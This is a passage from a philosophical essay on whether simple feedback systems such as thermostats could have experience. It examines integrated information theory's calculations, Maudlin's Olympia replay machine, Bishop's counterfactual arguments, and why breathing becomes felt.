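But the condition is meant to be sufficient, so any controller that met it would have some experience, no matter how simple it was or how few outputs it had. Meeting it may not take much. The metal contacts in many thermostats wear a little each time they switch the heater, until they fail. Every time such a thermostat treats the room as too cold, it uses up part of its working life, and no other device can take on that wear. Khadangi could reply that the distinction still belongs to the householder.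 But a thermostat that learned its own set point, and whose contacts wore out in the same way, would be much harder to exclude.

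## Whether conscious content needs alternatives

Even if a very simple controller had some experience, the experience might seem unable to present anything. Someone who sees a traffic light as red sees it as red and not green, and it is hard to see how a system that can do only one thing could mark such a difference. We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Conscious content presents things as being one way rather than another.
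2. A system can have such content only if it could be in different states, and only if the difference between them makes a difference to something.
3. A system with only one output has no such states.
4. So a system with only one output has no conscious content.

If "only one output" means a fixed response rule, the third step is false, because the 20 °C thermostat has such a rule and its two stored states affect the heater differently. The step is also false, though more plausible, if the phrase means a constant output. If someone cut the wire from a thermostat to its heater and added a memory chip that recorded every reading, the device would do nothing to its surroundings at any temperature, but 15 °C and 25 °C would still change the chip differently. Similarly, Scott Smith lay still while paralysed with curare, but he heard his colleagues say different things.

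So the third step also needs the premise that every difference between a system's states must appear in its output. Smith's case is good evidence against this. A defender could revise the step to be about internal outputs, as with the claim about choice. The third step would then be true, because nothing in a system with only one internal output would make a difference to anything, but the argument would no longer apply to the thermostat.

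The second step is the claim that content needs alternative states. Its most detailed defence comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. IIT holds that consciousness is the irreducible cause-effect power that a system's parts have over one another. "Irreducible" means that the power would be lost if the parts worked separately.

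### Possible states and frequent states

Shannon's measure of log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of possible states, applies when those states are equally likely. It gives 0 for a stuck switch and 1 for a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. If the states are not equally likely, the usual measure is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each state. If the heater is on 10% of the time, finding it on gives an observer log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits, and finding it off gives about 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits.

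By this measure, the same thermostat would carry 1 bit in a climate where the heater ran half the time and 0.08 bits where it ran 1% of the time. In a house so draughty that the heater never switched off, the thermostat would carry none, like the stuck switch.

IIT avoids this result because it doesn't depend on how often each state occurs. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the version of the theory that most researchers now discuss. They treat all of a system's possible states as equally likely beforehand and work out what would follow from each. Their reason is that an experience exists for the system that has it, whereas only an outside observer who kept records would know how often the heater had been on. They also reject averages, because an experience belongs to the state a system is in now.

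Tononi had given a simpler reason in 2004. Someone could lie in a coma for days, wake for one second and fall back into it. The person would be conscious for that second without having time to go through many states, so it must be enough that the other states are available.

This seems right for what a system can distinguish. A smoke alarm that has sounded once in ten years can tell smoke from clean air as well as one that sounds every week. However, someone still has to decide what the possible states are, and the number of states depends on how finely they divide the system. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that IIT uses whichever division gives the highest integrated information. This at least takes the decision away from the observer.

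### Why "dark" means more to a person

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) imagined a person and a photodiode (a simple light sensor) in front of a blank screen that turns on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps when the screen is on and stays silent when it is off. Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything.

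Tononi's explanation is that the photodiode has two possible states, so entering one rules out only the other. The person could have seen any frame of any possible film, so seeing darkness rules out all of those frames as well as a lit screen, even though the person doesn't think about them. The photodiode's silent state can't even mean "dark" as opposed to "blue" or "loud", because the photodiode has no states for those.

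On Tononi's account, having many possible states isn't enough for consciousness. The sensor chip of an idealised camera has a million photodiodes and therefore 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but few people think that a camera is conscious. Tononi and David Balduzzi repeated this example in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008) and pointed out that the photodiodes don't affect one another, so someone could cut the chip into a million pieces without changing what it records. The chip therefore has a million separate small sets of alternatives rather than a single large set.

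Tononi also tried to show that alternatives matter to what an experience is like. In his example, a person sees only blue. The neurons that respond to blue are active, while others that could contribute to seeing red, hearing sounds or thinking are inactive. Tononi thought that if a surgeon removed the inactive neurons for red, the blue would become a less definite colour, perhaps like the colours that some colour-blind people see. If the surgeon then removed the neurons for shapes, sounds and thoughts, he thought the experience of blue would gradually disappear. The remaining neurons might still distinguish blue light from other light, but only as a photodiode does.

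Ordinary experience doesn't test this prediction. People who go deaf don't report that blue looks different, but deafness usually results from damage to the ear, which leaves the brain's hearing areas in place. So on Tononi's view, their alternatives are mostly still there. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, objects that the whole theory rests on the conjecture that what is absent from perception may matter more than what is present, and that Tononi supports this conjecture only with his own intuition.

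I think the critique identifies a real gap in the argument by Albantakis and colleagues. They start from the claim that every experience is specific, or "the way it is", which is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that the experience could have been different. The number 7 is specific, for example, and could not have been 8. A creature that could only ever experience one shade of blue might have an experience just as specific as ours, even though it could never notice that the shade was blue and not red. We find it hard to say what such an experience would present, but that may be because we learned our words for colours by comparing colours.

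Some evidence links human consciousness to a large set of available states. Barrett and colleagues report that researchers have stimulated people's brains with a magnetic pulse and recorded the electrical response at the scalp. In conscious people, the response spread widely and differed from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stayed near the site of the pulse and was much the same at every electrode. Tononi described the sleeping cortex as a network whose neurons either all fire or all stay silent, whatever disturbs it, which would leave it with hardly more alternatives than a thermostat. But Barrett and colleagues note that other theories can also explain the results. The experiments also compared conscious states with unconscious ones, so they can't show that each particular content depends on the alternatives to it.

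Even if IIT is right, it doesn't support the third step of the argument from content. The alternatives in IIT are states of the system, and they don't have to lead to different behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues concluded that "will", the sense that experience offers an opportunity for action, isn't essential to experience, because people can conceive of experiences without it and can have them in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

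### What IIT implies about a thermostat

Sources disagree about whether a thermostat is conscious under IIT. Elshatlawy and colleagues remark in a footnote that it could have an extremely rudimentary form of consciousness under the theory, because it takes in the temperature and produces different responses. A reader of a blog post by the neuroscientist Romain Brette objected that a thermostat would have none under the 2014 version, because signals inside it travel only one way. We can settle most of this disagreement by applying the definitions in Albantakis and colleagues' paper.

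The calculation starts with a candidate set of parts and the probability of each next state given each present one. Everything outside the set stays fixed in its current state. The calculation then cuts the set into pieces, replaces any influence across the cut with random noise, and measures how much less the present state determines about the set's past and future. The loss at the weakest cut is the integrated information, φₛ ("phi"), measured in intrinsic bits. A set of parts is conscious if its φₛ is above zero and higher than that of every set that overlaps it.

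If a sensor controls a switch but the switch has no influence on the sensor inside the box, a cut that blocks only signals from the switch to the sensor removes nothing. φₛ is measured at the weakest cut, so it is zero. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) allows one-way cuts because a part that receives signals but sends none back has no role in determining the state of the rest, so it doesn't belong to the same whole.

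Brette replied to his reader that a thermostat isn't exactly one-way, because it is coupled to its surroundings. The switch affects the sensor through the heater and the air. But if the candidate set is only the box on the wall, the calculation holds the heater and the air fixed, so the switch can't affect the sensor and φₛ is still zero. A candidate set that includes the heater and the air could have a φₛ above zero, but any experience would then belong to the whole circuit and not to the thermostat. That set would also need a higher φₛ than every set that overlaps it, including any small cluster of parts in the heater. Nobody can check this at present because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, researchers have not calculated these quantities for any real physical system, and the theory doesn't define them well enough to do so.

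The verdict changes when two parts affect each other. Suppose that at each step part A takes on B's state and B takes on A's, so their present state fully determines their next state. Cutting one link makes one part's next state random and loses 1 intrinsic bit. Cutting both lowers the probability of the actual next state from 1 to 1/4 and loses log₂ 4 = 2 intrinsic bits. The loss per link is the same in both cases, and IIT uses the larger total in such a tie, so φₛ is 2. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* describes a pair like this as arguably the simplest integrated system one can study.

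Tononi, Masafumi Oizumi and Albantakis had already used such a pair in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) as an example of a "minimally conscious" photodiode. Its detector receives two light signals and one signal from a second part, the predictor, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. The predictor copies the detector's last state. If both lights are on, the detector turns on, and if neither is on, it turns off, whatever the predictor's state. If only one light is on, the detector takes the predictor's last state, so the pair keeps its earlier state.

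The 20 °C thermostat works the same way, since it also keeps its earlier state between its two thresholds. Its φₛ therefore depends on the temperature under the definitions of Albantakis and colleagues. At 18 °C the next stored state will be "on" whatever the present one is, so the stored bit does not affect its own next state and φₛ is zero. At 20 °C the bit determines its own next state, and φₛ is 1. A single part can count as a whole system, and Marshall and colleagues give an example with a φₛ of 0.49. If an electronic thermostat stores its bit in two parts that copy each other, φₛ at 20 °C is 2.

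So a thermostat without a gap between its thresholds, such as Elshatlawy and colleagues' two-state model, gets zero at every temperature. Their footnote fits Tononi's 2004 formula better, which adds the influence in both directions. Under that formula, a sensor that controls a switch would get 1 bit even though the switch never affects the sensor.

A more recent revision changes the answer again. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system must provide its own alternatives. If a single part always keeps its present state, an experimenter can set it to 0 or 1 and see a difference, but a part left alone in state 1 will only ever be in state 1. For the part itself, they say, there is no difference to be made. They therefore add a second quantity. If the part keeps its state with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, then:

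- specification = *p* log₂(2*p*)
- differentiation = −log₂ *p*
- φₛ = the smaller of the two

A perfectly reliable part has a specification of 1 but a differentiation of 0, so its φₛ is 0. A part that changes state at random has a differentiation of 1 but a specification of 0. φₛ peaks at about 0.43 when a part keeps its state about 74% of the time.

| Arrangement | φₛ, 2022 definitions | φₛ, 2025 revision |
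|---|---|---|
| Sensor that controls a switch one way | 0 | 0 |
| Stored bit, room at 18 °C | 0 | 0 |
| Stored bit, room at 20 °C | 1 | 0 |
| Two parts that copy each other | 2 | 0 |
| Stored bit at 20 °C that flips by mistake one time in ten | 0.76 | 0.15 |

The revision comes closer than any earlier version of IIT to the idea that a thermostat feels nothing because it has no alternatives. But it also has the strange consequence that making a thermostat more reliable would reduce whatever experience it had. No real part is perfectly reliable, so a real stored bit would have a φₛ slightly above zero (about 0.0014 at one mistake in a thousand steps), and φₛ would fall as errors became rarer.

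It also isn't clear that content needs alternatives of this kind. For a thermostat's state to present the room as cold, it seems to matter that the state would have been different in a warm room. The state of a perfectly reliable thermostat varies with temperature in this way, and does so more consistently than the state of one that makes mistakes. Mayner and colleagues may have found a condition for a system to exist for itself, in IIT's sense, but a system can distinguish cold from warm without meeting it.

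We can't work out any of these numbers from a thermostat's behaviour. Two thermostats could switch their heaters at the same temperatures while one stored its bit in a single part and the other in two. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) accepts that, under IIT, two systems can behave identically and differ in experience. Critics object that no observation of behaviour could then confirm the theory. She answers that people can test it against their own experience. That may work for human brains, but it gives us no way to test what IIT implies about a thermostat.

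### Brette's thermostat

In the blog post *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette argues against using information in this sense at all. An engineer knows which state of the thermostat goes with a cold room and which with a warm one, but the thermostat has only its own states. Someone could replace its temperature sensor with a light sensor or a random number generator, and the rest of the device would work exactly as before. Brette concludes that only an outside observer can link the thermostat's state to temperature, so the thermostat can't be conscious of temperature.

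A reader pointed out that an electric current in the visual part of a person's brain can make them see a flash when there is no light. This shows that an experience can occur without its usual cause, which Brette could accept. But his point is about what makes a state a state *of* temperature, and the flash doesn't explain that either.

There is a better reply for a thermostat in a working loop. Turning on the heater eventually changes the thermostat's input signal if that signal comes from a temperature sensor, but not if it comes from a random number generator. So the thermostat's connection with temperature exists in the circuit whether or not anyone is observing it. It remains unclear whether the device itself could ever detect that connection.

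Brette imagined a tiny scientist inside the thermostat who sees a signal with two values and tries to work out the laws of their world. In an ordinary thermostat, which Brette called "locked-in", the signal "cold" always triggers heating and "warm" always stops it. The signal and the action coincide, so the scientist in effect observes one thing that switches back and forth. If the scientist could decide when to heat, they would find that heating changes the signal after a delay, and that the signal changes back after a time that depends on how long the heating lasted. These laws would amount to a concept of temperature from the inside.

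The locked-in scientist can't find these laws because the records fit two explanations. Heating may end the cold, or cold spells may always end by themselves and heating may make no difference. To tell which is true, the scientist would need to see a cold spell without heating. The gap between the thresholds doesn't help, because inside it the heater is on only after a cold spell and off only after a warm one. The scientist still couldn't separate the heater's effect from that of what came before.

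However, the scientist doesn't need a choice to solve this problem. A faulty fuse that sometimes stopped the heater would provide the missing cold spells, as long as the scientist could tell that the heater was off. So would a timer that skipped the heating on random days. The scientist needs the action to vary independently of the signal, and a way to store and compare the results. A device with a fixed response rule could meet both requirements. An ordinary thermostat that was free to act at random would still learn nothing, because its one bit of memory can't hold the results.

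Brette's example is therefore a good reason to doubt that a thermostat's experience, if it had any, would be about temperature or the effects of heating. It doesn't show that the experience would have no content. Brette says the scientist in the locked-in thermostat still observes a signal that changes from one value to another. Similarly, a hum still sounds like something to people who don't know what causes it or how to influence it. IIT allows for experiences with this little content, since Barrett and colleagues say that an experience needs at least one component but could have only one. For a thermostat, that component might be just a difference between two states, with nothing to make either state feel warm.

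## Whether an alternative that is never used can matter

Imagine two identical rooms on a day so cold that a heater running constantly can only just hold each one at 20 °C. Each room has a thermostat set to 20 °C, but one thermostat's switch contacts have overheated and welded shut. Both heaters are already on at dawn and stay on until midnight. The working thermostat would turn its heater off above 20.5 °C, but the room never gets that warm.

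The same current flows in both rooms, and the air warms by the same amount. The thermostats differ only in what they would have done. If the sun had come out and warmed both rooms to 21 °C, the working thermostat would have turned its heater off and the welded one would have left its heater on. If thermostats had any experience, could theirs differ for this reason alone?

Some theories allow an alternative that is never used to matter. By Chalmers's double-aspect principle, the working switch carries one bit of information and the welded switch carries none. IIT gives a similar result if the position of the switch is the thermostat's stored bit. Under IIT's 2022 definitions, a working switch has a φₛ of 1 at 20 °C, but a welded one has a φₛ of 0 because it can't influence its own next position. If the contacts welded at noon, any experience that the thermostat had in the morning might end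 then, although the heater and the air carried on exactly as before.

Anyone who says that a system feels nothing because it lacks alternatives has to accept, roughly, that an alternative can affect whether a system feels anything even if the system never uses it, and so even if it is not part of what happens. Many people will find this hard to believe.

### A machine that replays a single run

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin used an imaginary machine to argue that alternatives a system never uses can't affect whether it feels anything. He was arguing against the computational theory of consciousness, which holds that running the right program is enough for an experience.

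A household example shows how the machine works. Someone records the times at which a thermostat turns a heater on and off on Monday. On Tuesday the weather is exactly the same, and a clockwork timer switches the heater at the recorded times. The heater does what it did on Monday, but the timer does not respond to the temperature. Suppose a real thermostat is also on standby, with a catch that would stop the timer and start the thermostat if the temperature differed from Monday's. The arrangement would then respond correctly to any weather. But the temperature never differs from Monday's, so the catch never moves and the timer alone controls the heater.

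Maudlin did the same with a machine called Klara, which has a toothache if the computational theory is true. Klara is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Maudlin then described how to build another machine, Olympia, that replays the run in which Klara has the toothache:

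1. Arrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara visits one of them twice, put a trough in each place and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
2. Build an arm that travels along the row once and fills or empties the same troughs as Klara did, without checking what is in them.
3. Put a float in each trough at the water level that Klara found there, with a latch that opens as the arm passes.
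4. Connect each float by a chain to a copy of Klara that has a block of wood jamming its gears. If the water level is ever different, the float moves and pulls out the block. The arm stops, and that copy takes over from the right point in the program.

The arm by itself makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. Once the copies are in place, Olympia would respond correctly to any tape, so it counts as running Klara's program. But with the original tape, no float moves and every copy stays still.

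Maudlin argued that three claims now conflict:

- **Sufficiency.** Running the right program on the right tape is enough for a toothache.
- **Necessity.** Nothing has an experience unless it performs a computation that isn't trivial.
- **Supervenience.** What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache, while necessity implies that the arm alone does not, because it ignores its input. But the physical activity is the same with and without the idle copies, so supervenience implies that either both have a toothache or neither does.

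Maudlin considered a much smaller change, since adding so much machinery might seem to change the activity. A thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy without touching them, and would jam the copy if it ever started. Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other tapes, so it is no longer running the program. A defender of the computational theory would have to say that the toothache has gone. In another version, the chains rust a little between runs. Once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache would have to stop, even though no chain has ever moved.

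A defender could reply that a difference in what *would* happen is a difference in physical activity. Maudlin answered with a pinball machine in which a ball always takes the same path. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never touches, the ball still takes that path for the same reasons, because those pins would have mattered only if the ball had gone another way. This seems right, and it also applies to the weld, which would have mattered only in a warmer room.

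Maudlin kept supervenience and rejected sufficiency, and with it the computational theory. Someone who rejected necessity instead could say that the arm alone has a toothache. A system could then feel something even if it did the same thing whatever its input. Anyone who thinks the weld could remove an experience has to reject supervenience.

Maudlin defended supervenience partly by asking how the rest of the machine could "know" about a piece of metal that touches nothing. But a property can depend on something without any signal passing between them. For example, a woman stops being the tallest person in her village when someone taller moves in, though nothing has happened to her. Maudlin would answer that being in pain isn't like being the tallest, because a pain exists completely while someone feels it. That is plausible, but proponents of IIT dispute it, because they think the states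 a system could have been in are part of what makes its present experience what it is.

### Why running a program seems to need alternatives

The computational theory could avoid the conflict if a system didn't need unused alternatives to run a program, but then almost anything could run any program. Bishop (2002) explains why in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, using a simple machine of Alan Turing's. The machine is a wheel that moves to the next of its three positions every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp comes on in the third position. With the brake off, the wheel repeats positions 1, 2, 3.

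A counter that runs from 1 to 6 goes through the same sequence as the wheel if we call its states 1 and 4 "first position", 2 and 5 "second position", and 3 and 6 "third position". Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a similar relabelling works for any ordinary physical object, because its complete physical state keeps changing and never repeats. If he is right, and the human mind runs a program, a rock could run that program too.

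Chalmers replied that the counter has copied only one run. A brake would have stopped the wheel, but nothing in the counter corresponds to that possibility. Bishop quotes him as calling a single sequence without branches "a completely uninteresting kind of structure", which a clock and a dial could provide. In Chalmers's view, a system runs a program only if it would also have gone into the right states given different input.

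This is a good reason to deny that rocks run programs, but it is about what "running a program" means. A recording of a conversation isn't a conversation, because the voices on it would have said the same things whatever the listener said. It doesn't follow that an experience must depend on unused responses too. Someone could agree with Chalmers about programs and conclude, as Maudlin did, that running one isn't enough for experience.

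Maudlin's argument also doesn't need Putnam's claim about rocks. The philosopher Colin Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes the opposite, that the requirement about other inputs is enough to stop every complex object from running every program. Olympia meets that requirement, which creates the conflict.

### Deleting alternatives one at a time

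Bishop's own argument starts from a robot that is assumed to have experiences because of its program. The robot looks at a red square throughout and keeps reporting its colour. At each point where the program could branch, someone deletes the branch that the robot doesn't take. After enough deletions, only one sequence of steps remains, as in the counter. Bishop calls the original robot R1 and the final one R2.

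If alternatives matter, R1 might see bright red while R2 sees nothing. Somewhere between them, deleting a branch the robot never used would have to change the experience. Bishop thinks this is implausible and concludes that R1 and R2 must have the same experience. Since Putnam's relabelling would then give any physical object the same sequence of states, Bishop argues that every object would have the experience too. He takes this to show that running a program can't explain experience. A 2006 conference talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, presents his argument as a dilemma. If computation doesn't require strong causal connections, whether something computes depends too much on the observer, but if it does require them, unused steps seem to affect experience.

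In a real robot, deleting a branch could mean either of two changes. The robot might stop checking the colour and simply go to the next step. R1 checked the colour on every run, so this changes the robot's activity, and Maudlin's supervenience claim no longer implies that its experience stays the same. Or the robot might go on checking the colour but jam if the square were blue. Its activity is then the same as before, and it is much harder to believe that its experience of red has faded. This suggests that experience depends on whether the input is actually guiding the robot, not on how many other things the robot could do.

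According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that R2, unlike R1, isn't sensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replied with a case in which the link between R1's camera and its image memory is damaged, so that the memory always holds a picture of a red square. R1 is now insensitive to its surroundings too, but its program receives the same data and goes through the same steps, so he concluded that its experience would be the same. The example counts against the view that experience requires a working connection with the outside world. But R1 still has its unused branches and would respond differently if the stored image changed, so the example doesn't show that removing those branches would leave its experience unchanged.

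### Which parts carry the alternative

Several philosophers have tried to defend the computational theory by denying that Olympia runs the program. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Olympia's arm would move the same way even if the troughs held different amounts of water, at least until a float moved, so the water isn't causing the movements. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. If Olympia isn't computing when it replays the run, the computational theory doesn't imply that it has a toothache, and the three claims no longer conflict.

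Maudlin accepts part of this. In a footnote he discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone separates all the neurons in a brain and gives each one a device that makes it fire at the usual moments. Every neuron fires as before, but none makes another fire. Maudlin agrees that this replay has lost something important. He thinks a theory of experience has to consider the active causal connections between parts as well as what the parts would have done. So his supervenience claim doesn't imply that a brain and a replay of its firing pattern have the same experience. It would do so only if "activity" meant which neurons fire and when, and not what makes them fire.

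In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008), Colin Klein argues that whether a system is computing depends on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries out its operations, just as a glass is fragile because of its own material, whether or not there is a hammer nearby. On his view, extra structure elsewhere isn't necessary, so a system can run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on all of them.

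Suppose someone puts a wooden wedge a millimetre behind the switch of the working thermostat, so that the switch couldn't open if the room got warm. On the cold day, the switch never touches the wedge. By Klein's account, the thermostat could still be following its rule, just as a glass is still fragile if someone stands ready to catch it. The weld is harder to classify because it changes the switch itself.

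A more recent proposal tries to say which alternatives count. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require the parts that carry an alternative to be "load-bearing", meaning that they help to produce what the system is doing now. Their example has two stored values, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and an input *u*. At each step:

- next *x* = *y*
- next *y* = *x* if *u* = 0, and the opposite of *x* if *u* = 1

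The output is *x*. If *x* starts at 1, *y* starts at 0 and the input stays at 0, the output is 1, 0, 1, 0. If *y* had been set to 1 at the start, the output would have been 1, 1, 1, 1. The system never produces the second sequence, but the part that would have produced it also stores *y* on the actual run. A device that plays back a recording of 1, 0, 1, 0 has no *y* to set.

This gives a reason to treat Olympia's idle copies differently from unused states of a working part. Kanai and Ma mistakenly describe Olympia's arm as the idle component, although the arm does nearly all the moving and the copies of Klara stay still. Their condition still excludes the copies. It also lets the weld matter, because the switch carries the heater's current all day and the weld has removed one of its possible positions.

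The wedge is a problem for this proposal. The switch is a working part, but whether it could open depends on the wedge, which touches nothing. Kanai and Ma could say that the wedge lies outside the system, but Maudlin could put a similar obstacle inside it. Kanai and Ma's condition rules out alternatives that belong to idle parts, but it still lets idle objects affect the alternatives of working parts. The proposal also doesn't show that any alternatives matter to experience. Its main result is the conditional claim that if experience depends on this kind of organisation, then systems that share the organisation share the experience.

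### Silent neurons and inactivated neurons

A silent neuron is not firing but could, while an inactivated neuron can no longer fire. Neither is sending a signal, so they differ in the same way as the working switch and the welded one. Albantakis writes that, according to IIT, silent neurons with working connections may contribute to an experience. Inactivated neurons would not, because they no longer have cause-effect power over other neurons.

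A pair of parts that copy each other shows how this follows from the theory. If both parts are off, both stay off. Their φₛ is 2 under the 2022 definitions, because if either part had been on, the other would have turned on at the next step. Now suppose one part is inactivated, so that it can't turn on. Both parts still stay off, so their activity hasn't changed, but φₛ falls to 0 because blocking signals to the inactivated part makes no difference to what it does next. Under the 2025 revision, a perfectly reliable pair has a φₛ of 0 in both cases, but the two cases still differ for parts that sometimes copy incorrectly.

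IIT goes further. Albantakis reports that, according to the theory, changing the connections within the conscious part of the brain should change experience even if the activity stays the same. Maudlin's example of the two identical brain recordings is very close to this case. Suppose that, between the two recordings, someone cuts a connection that none of the firing neurons used. Maudlin thought the experience would obviously be the same, and he objected that the computational theory couldn't guarantee this. According to IIT, the cut could change the experience. So Maudlin's example can't refute IIT by itself, but it shows how surprising the theory's prediction is.

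People can lose consciousness during a seizure even though their brain activity is intense. Albantakis says that IIT explains this, since neurons that are already firing as much as they can don't respond to one another, a little like switches stuck on. But the activity in a seizure is also very different from normal activity, so someone who thinks that only present activity matters can explain the loss of consciousness too.

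A better test would change what neurons could do without changing what they are doing. Albantakis wrote in 2025 that the prediction about silent neurons was "currently under evaluation", and cited the first experiment in a project that Olcese and colleagues described in 2024. In principle, such a test needs neurons that are silent during some experience, a way to inactivate them briefly, and a way to find out whether the experience changes. For example, a researcher might inactivate neurons that respond to red while someone looks at a plain blue wall, and ask whether the wall looks any different. This would be a temporary version of the surgery that Tononi imagined.

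One difficulty is that few neurons in a waking brain are completely silent for long. Many fire occasionally without any obvious stimulus, and inactivating them would also stop this firing. If the wall then looked different, the loss of that firing might be the reason. Researchers would have to show that the neurons were silent anyway during the relevant period, and that inactivating them changed nothing else in the brain.

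The more serious difficulty is that neural activity also produces reports. If inactivating the silent neurons left every other neuron firing as before, the person's muscles would receive the same signals and produce the same report, even if the experience had changed. A different report therefore means activity changed somewhere before the person spoke. Perhaps the inactivated neurons would normally have fired while the person was judging the colour, so inactivating them changed the judgement rather than the experience.

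So a report that the blue looked different would support IIT only if the researchers could rule out that explanation. They could inactivate the neurons while the wall was in view, then let the neurons recover before asking how the blue had looked. If people still reported a change, their judgement would be a less likely explanation. But the report would have to depend on some trace in the brain that inactivation had altered, and a critic could argue that a change in activity had left that trace.

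A report that nothing changed would support Maudlin's view that the experience depends on present activity, especially if the result were repeated and the inactivated neurons were ones that should matter a great deal according to IIT. Defenders of IIT could reply that the experience changed but the person could not report it, which would be consistent with their claim that two systems can behave identically and differ in experience. However, they could give the same reply to any negative result, which would make the prediction very hard to test.

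## What might have to be added to a feedback loop

Even if unused alternatives make no difference to experience, people feel some of their body's feedback loops and never feel others. Breathing is a good case to study because the same loop can go unfelt for hours and then become agonising.

### When breathing becomes felt

Cells in the brainstem set the rhythm of breathing, and sensors there and in the neck respond to carbon dioxide in the blood. A resting adult breathes about 6 litres of air a minute. If the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood rises by 1 millimetre of mercury from its normal value of about 40, breathing typically increases by about 2 litres a minute, which removes the extra gas. The loop works throughout sleep and for most of the day while people are thinking about other things.

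People start to feel the need to breathe when the usual response fails. A diver who has stayed down too long feels air hunger, an urgent and very unpleasant need to breathe. A runner may breathe ten times as much air as someone at rest without feeling suffocated, because the extra breathing keeps carbon dioxide down. The feeling doesn't always match the body's need. Someone who breathes pure nitrogen is running out of oxygen but still gets rid of carbon dioxide, and may pass out without any sense of suffocation. Air hunger seems to depend on what the sensors in the breathing feedback loop register, and on whether breathing brings the reading back to normal.

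The pupil never seems to reach this point. In very bright light it narrows as far as it can, and if that isn't enough, the person squints and turns away. They feel the glare, but not the pupil's failure to narrow any further. Small pupils give a sharper image and large ones are better at detecting faint light, as Mathôt (2018) explains in *Pupillometry*. The pupil balances these two benefits without anyone feeling a conflict.

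### Competition for the voluntary muscles

In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella traced the difference to the muscles involved. Smooth muscle changes the size of the pupil, while breathing uses skeletal muscle, the kind that people can move at will. Morsella proposed that a few large systems in the brain compete for control of skeletal muscle. One deals with practical actions such as crossing a room or lifting a lid. Others deal with bodily needs and are inflexible. The system for air, for example, produces an urge to inhale even in someone trapped under ice, who would drown if they inhaled.

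On Morsella's theory, these systems can jointly influence an action only through experience. *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and "Conscious Broadcasting"* (Poehlman, Jantz and Morsella, 2012) gives the example of a swimmer holding her breath. She feels both the urge to inhale and the need to resist it, and both affect what she does. If she were unconscious, only one of them could control her muscles, and she might breathe in water.

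Morsella concluded that the brain can combine conflicting sights and sounds unconsciously, but not rival plans for skeletal muscle. When a ventriloquist performs, for example, the audience's eyes and ears give conflicting information about where the voice comes from, but people hear it coming from the puppet. One of his testable predictions was that flashing the word "endure" too briefly for people to see it should never help them keep a hand in painfully cold water.

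Morsella also noted that people can hold their breath only while conscious. This is weaker evidence, because someone who passes out loses many abilities at once. Rosenthal (2008) names Morsella among writers who overlook the difference between a conscious creature and a conscious mental state. A person who is awake still has many unconscious thoughts and desires, so the benefits of being awake don't show what a particular state gains by being conscious.

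Breathing also raises a difficulty. The diaphragm is skeletal muscle, yet it works all night without producing any feeling. Someone who is choking, on the other hand, may have no conflict, since every system in their brain favours taking a breath. Morsella answers that the systems contribute to experience all the time, whether or not they conflict, much as traffic lights keep running on an empty road. That accounts for the choking person's experience, but makes it harder to explain why ordinary breathing goes unnoticed. He could say that a satisfied need contributes very little, but then the felt difference would come from the unmet need rather than from competition between systems.

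Morsella guessed that people who had to control their pupils to get food still wouldn't feel them change, because evolution had already settled which processes experience serves. Eberhardt, Grön and colleagues (2021), in *Direct voluntary control of pupil constriction and dilation*, later described a man who could widen his pupils by about 0.8 mm and narrow them by about 2.4 mm on command. They tested several indirect methods, such as changing focus, but none fully explained his control. He reportedly said that narrowing his pupils felt like tensing something. If that feeling comes from the pupils themselves, Morsella's guess was wrong. But the feeling could also be a sense of effort or come from other muscles around the eye.

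Morsella's theory gives little reason to deny that a thermostat feels, even though a thermostat has no skeletal muscle and no rival systems, and so lacks everything the theory connects with experience. Morsella limited the theory to humans and said there is nothing intrinsically special about skeletal muscle. He also accepted that an automaton could combine rival plans without experience, and proposed only that human evolution had found a different solution. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* objects that even brains can settle such competition without conscious access, because circuits deep in the brain can release one action while inhibiting the others.

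### Needs that the usual response cannot meet

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms suggests that the difference between conscious and unconscious feedback loops lies in what happens when the usual response fails. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he argued that the basic form of consciousness is affect, meaning feelings such as pain, hunger and air hunger. He thinks affect is an extension of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature within safe limits.

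Part of his evidence comes from children born without most of their cerebral cortex. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five of these children's families in 2004 and saw the children laugh, cry and prefer some toys and tunes to others. By contrast, damage to a small area of the brainstem can put a person into a coma. These observations support the idea that feeling doesn't depend on the cortex, although anyone who doubts that the brainless frog felt the acid could also doubt that the children's behaviour shows feeling.

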